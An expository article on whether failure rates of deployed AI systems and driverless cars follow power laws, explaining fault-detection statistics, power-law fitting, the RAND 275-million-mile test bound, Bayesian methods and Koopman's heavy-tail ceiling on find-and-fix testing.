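# Whether failure rates of deployed AI follow power laws, and how that changes the amount of testing needed

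## What it means for failures to follow a power law

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so doubling the first always changes the second by the same factor. City populations and the sizes of power cuts are familiar candidates, since a few very large cases make up much of the total. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the idea is usually called the "long tail". A driverless car copes with ordinary traffic but occasionally meets a situation nobody planned for, and a chatbot answers a small fraction of questions harmfully. If such failures come from a handful of common weaknesses, a modest amount of testing will expose most of them, but if they come from an enormous number of very rare weaknesses, testing will expose only a few. For some purposes, the testing needed then grows by a factor of thousands. Which pattern real systems show is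 an empirical question, and the answer depends on which quantity is supposed to follow the power law.

### Failures, faults and trials

Reliability engineers distinguish failures from the faults that cause them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. A fault is the known or supposed cause of the error that leads to the failure. It can lie dormant for years until the right conditions activate it. For example, a calendar program might have a bug that makes it crash only on 29 February. The bug is one fault, and each crash it causes is a separate failure.

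The distinction fits conventional software better than it fits a neural network, which may have no faulty line of code. In a neural network, a fault is best understood as a lasting weakness, such as a blind spot for overturned lorries or a chatbot's vulnerability to a style of prompt that gets past its safety training. Deciding where one weakness ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement, so any count of faults in an AI system depends on that judgement.

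A trial is one unit of testing or use, such as a mile driven, a program run, or a prompt with its answer. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per trial, either for one fault or for the whole system. If faults are rare and seldom coincide, the system's rate is the sum of its faults' rates. A system that fails once in 100 trials might therefore have a single fault with that rate, or a thousand faults that each cause a failure once in 100,000 trials.

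### The chance that a fault stays unseen

Suppose that every trial has the same probability r of triggering a given fault, regardless of earlier trials. The chance that the fault stays hidden through N trials is (1 − r)^N, which is very close to e^(−rN) when r is small. This is called the Poisson model because the number of failures the fault causes approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean rN, in which the probability of zero failures is e^(−rN). Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, study the same mathematics as balls thrown at boxes, where a box corresponds to a fault and a ball to a trial. They show that e^(−rN) differs from (1 − r)^N by at most N·r²·e^(−rN), which is negligible for rare faults.

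A test of N = 1,000 trials misses a fault that occurs at rate r with a probability of about e^(−rN). For a rate of 1 in 100, that probability is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. It rises to 37% for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99% for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Roughly, a test of N trials reveals faults with rates well above 1/N and misses most of those with rates well below it.

The two systems that each fail once in 100 trials will both fail about ten times in the test. All ten failures have the same cause in the system with one common fault, but in the system with a thousand rare faults they will almost always have ten different causes, leaving some 990 faults unseen. Find-and-fix testing is therefore much less effective when faults are rare.

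The formula has long been used in software engineering. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) gives it along with three conditions: the mix of inputs stays stable over time, every repair is perfect, and removing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others. Deployed AI can break all three. Users find new uses, which changes the mix of inputs, and retraining a model to fix one weakness may strengthen or weaken others. Trials also aren't always independent. A thousand miles driven around the same block, or a thousand prompts built from one template, provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials, so e^(−rN) overstates how thorough the test was.

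### Power laws, heavy tails and lognormals

Let x be some quantity that differs from failure to failure, say the cost of the damage. It follows a power law above a minimum value x_min if its probability density is proportional to x^(−α). The chance that a failure costs more than x is then

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−s), where s = α − 1.

Doubling x always divides this chance by 2^s, whether x goes from one dollar to two or from one billion to two, so a power law has no typical scale. The variance is infinite if s is 2 or less, and the average is also infinite if s is 1 or less. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the usual range of α as 2 to 3, which means s is between 1 and 2. In that range the average is finite, but the average of a sample approaches it slowly because a single huge value can still move it.

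An exponential distribution behaves quite differently. There P(X > x) = e^(−λx), and every fixed addition to x, rather than every doubling, divides the chance by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but they are not the only distributions that are. The usual rival is the lognormal, whose logarithm follows the bell curve:

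p(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

Lognormals tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together, which is a plausible story for a good many accidents.

The following table compares the three. The parameters make each distribution exceed 1 half of the time and exceed 10 once in 1,024 times; beyond those two points the curves go their own ways. (The exponential is 2^(−x), the lognormal has μ = 0 and σ = 0.743, and the power law has s = 2.71 and begins at 0.77.)

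| Chance of a value above | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10^30 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 2 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 3.4 billion |
| Power law | 1 in 2 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 524,000 |

An exponential distribution almost never produces a value above 100. The lognormal and the power law are both heavy-tailed, but the power law is about 6,500 times as likely as the lognormal to exceed 100. Between 1 and 10 the order is reversed, and the power law produces the fewest values. Someone who has seen only small and medium failures may therefore mistake the power law for the safest of the three.

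### Four meanings of "the long tail"

The "long tail" of AI failures may refer to any of four quantities. Each can follow a power law, with its own exponent.

- Failure rates across faults: the number of faults with a failure rate near r varies as r^(−(1+a)). The larger the fault-rate exponent a, the more very rare faults there are. The tail here lies at the small end, among rates close to zero.
- Discoveries over time: the number of different faults that testers have found after N trials grows as a power of N.
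- Severity: the chance that a failure does more harm than x falls as x^(−s), where s is the severity exponent.
- Success chances across prompts: an attacker tries each of a list of prompts again and again, and the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful answer after N attempts falls as N^(−b), where b is the prompt exponent.

Failure rates and discoveries are the most closely related. Gnedin and colleagues prove that with fixed rates and independent trials, and for an exponent a between 0 and 1, a power law in the rates is equivalent to discoveries that grow as N^a (both up to a factor that varies more slowly than any power). With a = 0.5, a hundred times as many trials turn up ten times as many faults. Their results also imply that in a long test, the share of discovered faults that have appeared exactly once approaches a, which provides a useful check. Discoveries grow differently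 under other distributions of rates. For example, if faults are ranked from most to least common and each is half as frequent as the one before it, discoveries grow only logarithmically, by about one new fault each time the number of trials doubles.

The equivalence does not hold outside the model. Bug reports per month may rise because more people are looking or have a better tool, even though the faults and their rates have not changed. The number of bugs found each month is therefore poor evidence about failure rates unless the number of trials each month is also known.

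Severity has to be considered separately, because one fault could cause harms of every size and a million faults could each cause the same ten-dollar loss. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 language models 10,000 factual questions each and scored the answers from 0 for correct to 4 for outright fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586, but the severity of DeepSeek's errors had a markedly heavier tail. This difference between how often models err and how badly they err is better supported than a second finding, that neither a pure power law nor a lognormal was the best fit for any of the 21 models. The second finding is weak because a scale that stops at 4 has no far tail to examine, and merging its nine levels into five almost destroyed the ranking of the models.

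*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the power law across prompts arises. If one attempt on a given prompt succeeds with probability p, the probability that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which declines exponentially with N. But p differs from prompt to prompt, and the average of many exponentials can be a power law. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is exactly 1/(N + 1), so after 99 attempts, 1% of the prompts still have no success. Almost all of these have a very small p, since a prompt with p = 0.5 would almost certainly have had a success much earlier.

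Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). This condition on the density failed in their data on 159 harmful prompts. Every prompt eventually worked against Meta's Llama 3 8B, so there was no large group of near-impossible prompts, and no power law appeared.

The prompt exponent does not measure how many faults a model has, because one weakness may make hundreds of prompts succeed, and a single prompt may succeed through any of several weaknesses. The exponent also depends on the list of prompts, so another researcher who wrote harder ones could get a different b from the same model. It also does not measure how much harm a successful answer does.

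### How to test a claimed power law

The traditional evidence for a power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Taking logarithms of the density gives ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, which is a line with slope −α. But other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, each cut off below 15, and all three looked roughly straight when plotted. On logarithmic axes a lognormal density is a parabola, and a short stretch of a wide parabola is hard to tell from a line.

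Estimating the exponent from the slope of the line is also risky. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a line to the histogram, they got an estimate of 1.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. Widening the bins towards the tail, a common remedy, lowered the estimate to 1.19. Fitting a line to the cumulative distribution was much more accurate, but with either method, a close fit doesn't prove that the data follow a power law.

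Their own procedure has become the usual standard, and it begins with the exponent. For n values x_i above a known minimum, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, is

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

with a standard error of about (α̂ − 1)/√n. A hundred failures and an estimate of 2.5 thus leave an uncertainty of about 0.15.

Real data seldom follow a power law all the way down, so the next step is to choose a lower cutoff, x_min. The analyst tries each possible x_min, fits the exponent to the data above it, and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted law (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The analyst then picks the cutoff with the smallest gap. Setting the cutoff too low biases the exponent, and setting it too high throws away data. In a deliberately hard test, the method needed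 about 1,000 values above the cutoff to work well, which is a lot if each value is a serious accident.

The analyst then tests how well the law fits. A computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits a power law to each, and records how far each data set lies from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets that lie further from their fits than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value doesn't confirm the power law, because their lognormal and exponential samples also passed the test when they had 100 values or fewer.

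For that reason, the last step is to compare the power law with other distributions. A likelihood-ratio test shows which of two distributions makes the data more probable, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Often it is not, so the data are not enough to choose between the two.

Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that others had believed to follow power laws. The test ruled out a power law for seven, including the intensities of earthquakes and the sizes of forest fires. Of the remaining 17, the evidence was truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in English text. They could rule out the lognormal in just one of the 24. When two curves fit equally well, the choice between them makes no difference inside the range of the data. Beyond that range, Clauset and colleagues point out, conclusions "can differ enormously", and the risk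 of a large deployment lies there, in the far tail.

Researchers disagree about whether the procedure is too strict. It treats observations as independent, and *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) shows that allowing for correlations leads to fewer rejections and wider margins of error. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), which is about networks, argues that real data are never pure power laws and that no finite sample can refute an approximate power law in the tail. This seems mathematically right, but it makes the claim that data follow an approximate power law nearly empty. For planning tests, it is enough to ask whether roughly the same exponent holds from the failure rates a test can measure down to the rates that matter in use.

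The procedure is also harder to apply to failure rates than to severities, because it needs a list of measured values and nobody observes a fault's rate directly. Testers can only count how many times each fault has appeared, and the faults that have never appeared are missing from the list. In experiments with prompts, the tester knows how many prompts never produced a failure, and Schaeffer and colleagues use that number in their fit.

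### Incident counts without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, but public records of AI incidents often include only the number of failures. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. If a company's crashes double while its mileage quadruples, its crash rate halves, but the published count shows only the doubling. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that learns of crashes from customers. In June 2025, NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

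Records of AI incidents in general are even less precise. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people notice and report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use causes harm. A single entry may also concern one person or a whole population of users. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that those twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

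News coverage also biases incident counts, in both directions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI raises the number of reported incidents while usage is also growing, but incidents that have become routine may no longer make the news. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific volunteer often supplies most of the articles, and one such volunteer would stop when they ran out of time or could find no articles with new information.

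These gaps can produce a heavy tail or exaggerate one. If a hundred chatbots are equally safe per conversation but a few have most of the users, incidents per chatbot will have a long tail that reflects only the distribution of users. Or if severity follows a power law with s = 2.5, and the chance that newspapers report an incident rises in proportion to the harm, the reported incidents will follow a power law with s = 1.5. They will form just as straight a line on a logarithmic plot, and they will pass the test of Clauset and colleagues.

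## The 275-million-mile calculation: bounding a failure rate by testing

Testers can calculate an upper limit on a system's failure rate from how much it has been used and how many times it has failed. The best-known example is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, which calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than that, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death.

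### The zero-failure bound

The formula for missing a single fault also applies to a whole system: if it fails at rate r per trial, its chance of getting through N independent trials without a failure is about e^(−rN). A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean test less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the zero-failure bound is

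r ≤ 3/N.

If a chatbot answers 300 prompts without a harmful answer, its rate of harmful answers is at most about 1%, and 3,000 clean answers would lower the limit to 0.1%. Kalra and Paddock use the exact version, N = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R = 1 − r is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. For the human death rate this gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

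A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Testing for more common harms takes far less driving, with 3.9 million miles for injuries, which human drivers report at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million for crashes, which they report at a rate of 190 per 100 million. Testing the death rate takes 422 million miles at 99% confidence but only 64 million at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

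The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate from the number of miles driven without a failure. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million that the robotaxi company Waymo had reported by then (robotaxis have driven much further since). Even if nobody had died in those 20 million miles, they would only have shown that the rate was below 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate.

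"95% confidence" means that a fleet worse than human drivers would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the cars are safe enough. Good fleets often fail too. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would do so 74% of the time.

### A few deaths, or a small improvement

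If k people die during the test, the tester needs enough miles that k or fewer deaths would have been only 5% likely at the human rate. Writing m for the number of deaths expected at that rate, m = rN, the condition is

e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05.

Kalra and Paddock give the exact binomial form of this equation without working through examples. Solving it for the human death rate gives these distances:

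| Deaths in the test | Deaths expected at the human rate (m) | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the required test. A company can't start with the shortest test and extend it if somebody dies, because that gives a bad fleet two chances to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass at either 275 or 435 million miles 7.6% of the time, rather than the 5% for a single test of fixed length. A sound plan either fixes the length in advance or accounts for the extra chance.

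Showing that the cars are better than human drivers by a modest margin is much harder. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, it has only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so its makers would have to plan for a test with many deaths in it. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ the fleet's. Kalra and Paddock's formula for a test that wrongly passes a bad fleet 5% of the time, and correctly passes this good one 80% of the time, is

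N = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))² ≈ 11.3 billion miles.

Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The difference of 25 is about two and a half times the chance variation in the fleet's count, which is roughly the square root of 99. With 5 billion miles, the test would show that the fleet is safer only half the time. The distance needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two death rates, so detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

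Even these figures assume that the human rate is fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND later gave a figure of 1.12 for 2015. The length of the test also depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their 100 cars. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replied that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. The same fleet would complete 275 million miles in about five months. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a large deployment, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

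### Why the number of faults makes no difference

None of these calculations mentions faults. Suppose a system has faults with rates r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, which cause failures independently. The chance that none of them causes a failure in N trials is

e^(−r₁N) · e^(−r₂N) · e^(−r₃N) · … = e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)N),

which depends only on the sum of the rates. A system with a total rate of 1 in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials cleanly, whether it has one fault or a thousand. The same holds if its fault rates follow a power law, whatever the exponent. The result carries over to tests with a few failures, because independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count.

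A long tail of rare faults therefore does not increase the 275 million miles of testing required, provided the system does not change and the trials are representative of its use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a test ends at the first failure, the tester need not consider whether one fault hides another, because only the time to the first failure counts.

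A test with no failures doesn't show where the remaining risk lies. It could all come from one weakness that appears only in snow, or from thousands of unrelated ones. The difference doesn't affect the bound until somebody repairs a fault or the conditions of use change.

### Unrepresentative, repeated and misjudged trials

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 1% of the 275 million miles driven without a death were in snow, those 2.75 million miles alone show only that the death rate in snow is below 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. Suppose the company then moves the fleet to a city where 20% of driving is in snow. In the worst case, where all deaths happen in snow, the old test is compatible with a death rate there of about 22 per 100 million miles, twenty times the original bound. If the death rate were the same in all weather,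 the move would make no difference.

Companies can also make a test unrepresentative by choosing easy roads. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua warn of "low value" miles on empty roads. They also doubt that simulators can supply the missing miles. A simulator may predict one driving program's crash rate correctly but get the next one's wrong if the new program occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled. All three worked for Mobileye, which was promoting its own mathematical model of safe driving as an alternative to mileage, but their argument about simulators doesn't depend on that model.

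Trials may not be independent, because failures can come in clusters. A single crash may kill several people, and a chatbot that gives one harmful answer may give similar ones to every rewording of the question. If failures always came in runs of ten, there would be only a tenth as many runs as failures, so a test of N trials with no failures would bound the rate at about 30/N instead of 3/N. The problem is severe when trials follow each other closely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as a trial, and concede that independence is "only approximate, at best", since one decision often affects the next.

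The tester must also notice every failure for the bound to hold. If only half of all failures are noticed, a test with no noticed failures bounds the true rate at 6/N, and the required distance doubles from 275 million miles to 550 million. Deaths are hard to overlook, but Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. This undercount makes human drivers look safer than they are, so a company that records every crash its cars have will look worse than it should in comparison.

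Test cars usually carry a safety driver who takes over when something seems about to go wrong, so a test without deaths is evidence about the car and driver together. To judge the car alone, engineers have to reconstruct what it would have done if the driver had not intervened. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for an automatic monitor that brakes when it detects danger. If no accident follows, the braking either prevented one or was unnecessary, and only a simulation of what would have happened without it can suggest which. They also show that when logs record that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious analysis can yield dangerously optimistic conclusions.

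### What an update does to the evidence

Makers of driverless cars change their software constantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that changing a single line of the planning code after 30 billion miles of testing would mean starting the test again. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence.

How much earlier testing still counts after a software update depends on what the tester assumes about the update. Suppose a company releases ten versions of its software, and each drives 27.5 million miles without a death. The combined 275 million miles put an upper bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on the average death rate of the ten versions. The newest version's own 27.5 million miles bound its rate only at 10.9. If no update made the cars more dangerous, the newest version is at least as safe as the average, so the bound of 1.09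 applies to it too. But if the last update might have introduced a fault, the first nine versions' miles provide no evidence about that fault.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be to run the repaired system for a long time. Engineers may be able to show that a change to a conventional program leaves most of the code unaffected, but this is much harder with a retrained neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions of machine-learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

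Updates also undermine the calculation for tests with one or two deaths. The figures of 435 and 578 million miles hold only if the company changes nothing after each death. In practice it would investigate and probably alter the software, and regulators would want it to. The altered car might well be safer, but most of the evidence would come from the earlier version.

### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers met these limits before carmakers did. Rules for civil airliners call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Most airliners also have many critical systems, and each adds risk.

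Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. One failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

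Repairing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which each repair cut a program's failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bug rates that shrink by a constant factor do not follow a power law, and this example has only a couple of dozen bugs to find. Testing takes so long because the required failure rate is very low, even without a heavy tail.

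Another hope was that redundancy would avoid the problem. If three separately written programs vote on each decision, and each errs once in a million runs, two will err together only about three times in a trillion, provided their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli object that testers can't establish independence without measuring joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli's argument remains a serious objection to any safety case that multiplies small probabilities, including those for cars with separate camera and radar systems.

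Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. The tester starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. If the tester starts with no useful knowledge and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only one chance in eleven of surviving the next 10,000. To be confident that the system will survive for much longer than the test lasted, the tester must have had good reasons for confidence before testing.

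In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini revisited this argument and found that it still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubts were now about whether the simulated environment was right and whether the program that judged the outputs could be trusted. They also corrected a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the resources available for testing.

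### Adding evidence from before the test

Good reasons for prior confidence in a car should reduce the number of test miles it needs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) takes such reasons into account with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and when failures are rare, the exact shape of that distribution can determine the answer. In the conservative method, the assessor gives only a probability θ that the car already meets some ambitious target failure rate ε, and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit these two statements.

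In their main example, the target is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the aim is to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as humans. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. With probability θ the cars exactly meet the target, and otherwise they are very slightly worse than human drivers. Writing p for the human rate, each clean mile shifts the odds towards the first possibility, and the number of miles needed is

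N = [ln 19 − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε),

since 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% sure at the outset already has odds of 9 to 1, so the test has only to double them, roughly, which takes 69 million miles. One who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. The break-even point with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million is a prior confidence of about 50%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no test at all. The saving of 206 million miles for the confident assessor comes entirely from the strength of the prior belief.

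That belief becomes expensive if somebody dies. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The least favourable prior now places the confident 90% at that rate, where a death would be almost unbelievable, so a single death counts heavily against the cars. Applying their theorem to the human benchmark gives the following comparison:

| Method | No deaths | One death |
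|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| Zhao and colleagues, 90% prior confidence | 69 million miles | 1.56 billion miles |
| Zhao and colleagues, 10% prior confidence | 476 million miles | 1.96 billion miles |

After one death, the confident assessor needs as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's method would require after ten. The figure also depends on the assumed lowest rate, which is little more than a guess. Raising that rate a thousandfold, to one death in 10¹² miles, would lower the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. The assessor's method is therefore much more useful for a test without failures than for one with failures.

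Whether the method reduces the testing needed in practice depends on whether an assessor can justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety systems that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that finding strong enough grounds is an unsolved problem for driverless cars. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the target, however long the test.

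The same approach can give partial credit to old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer, and an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84% to 90%. More winter driving adds almost nothing, because it can't remove the assessor's remaining doubt about whether summer is no worse. The software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves updates to future work. Giving similar credit across an update would require grounds for believing that the new version is no worse than the old one, and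 such grounds are hard to find for a retrained neural network.

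## Rare road situations and the limits of finding and fixing faults

The number of faults in a system matters a great deal when makers of driverless cars use road testing to find and repair faults, but it makes no difference when a test only measures the failure rate. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated the difference in 2018 with two imaginary fleets.

### Koopman's two fleets

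In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines two fleets that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average. One fleet has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Both fleets drive a billion test miles, which Koopman puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Engineers permanently fix each weakness the first time it causes a surprise.

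The formula e^(−rN) confirms his results. In the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, rN is 10 for each kind, so each has a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected. The engineers have a 99.5% chance of finding all 100, and the average remaining rate is one surprise in 22 billion miles. In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, rN is 0.01. Its engineers find and repair about 995 of them, ten times as many as in the first fleet, but 99% of the failure rate remains, and the distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

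To make surprises ten times rarer, rN has to reach ln 10, or about 2.3. That takes 230 million miles if there are 100 kinds of surprise and 230 billion miles if there are 100,000.

Koopman calls this problem the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, he warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Neither of his example fleets has a heavy tail, because all the faults in each fleet are equally frequent. The fleet with 100,000 kinds of fault improves slowly because its faults are numerous and rare. The examples are also not evidence of what real roads are like. Koopman put a question mark in the label on his slide about the real world, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

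### How fast the residual failure rate falls

Real faults differ in frequency, so the general calculation has to add them up one by one. After T miles, a fault with rate r is still present with probability e^(−rT), and if present it contributes r to the failure rate. The expected residual failure rate is therefore

R(T) = Σ r · e^(−rT),

where the sum runs over all the faults the system had at the start. Now suppose that the fault rates follow a power law, so that the number of faults with a rate near r is C·r^(−(1+a)) up to some highest rate r_max. The sum becomes an integral:

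R(T) = ∫ r · C·r^(−(1+a)) · e^(−rT) dr = C ∫ r^(−a) · e^(−rT) dr.

Substituting u = rT brings the mileage outside the integral, which leaves

R(T) ≈ C · Γ(1 − a) · T^(−(1−a)).

Here Γ(1 − a) is the gamma function evaluated at 1 − a, which is a constant for a given a. The formula holds for any fault-rate exponent a below 1, as long as the test is long enough to expose the most common faults. A tenfold improvement then requires 10^(1/(1−a)) times as much testing in total.

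The table lists this multiplier for four values of a. The last column applies the full calculation to a fleet that starts with one surprise per million miles, where each of the most common faults appears once in 10 million miles.

| Fault-rate exponent a | Testing needed for each tenfold improvement | Miles between surprises after a billion test miles |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 times as much | 5 billion |
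| 0 | 10 times as much | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 11 million |
| 0.8 | 100,000 times as much | 2.7 million |

Reducing the rate of surprises from one per million miles to one per 100 million takes about 140 million test miles for the fleet with a = −1 and 79 billion for the fleet with a = 0.5. With a = 0.8, it takes 65 quadrillion miles, or roughly 22,000 years of all American driving at its 2013 level. Discoveries increase as T^a, so each tenfold reduction in the rate of surprises multiplies the total number of repairs by 10 at a = 0.5 and by 10,000 at a = 0.8.

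The number of faults is finite if a is below zero, but any a of zero or more, taken literally, implies infinitely many. At a = −1, faults are spread evenly between a rate of zero and the highest rate, so only 1% of them have rates below a hundredth of the maximum. At a = 0, as many faults appear once in 10 million to 100 million miles as once in 100 million to a billion, and each rarer tenfold band holds the same number again. At a = 0.5, each band holds about three times as many faults as the band of faults ten times more common.

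A real car can't have infinitely many distinguishable weaknesses, so the power law must stop at some lowest rate, r_min. This cutoff hardly matters until the test length approaches 1/r_min miles, after which the residual failure rate begins to fall exponentially. If a is 1 or more, the total failure rate would be infinite without a cutoff. With a cutoff, if a is well above 1, most of the risk comes from faults with rates close to r_min, much as in Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise.

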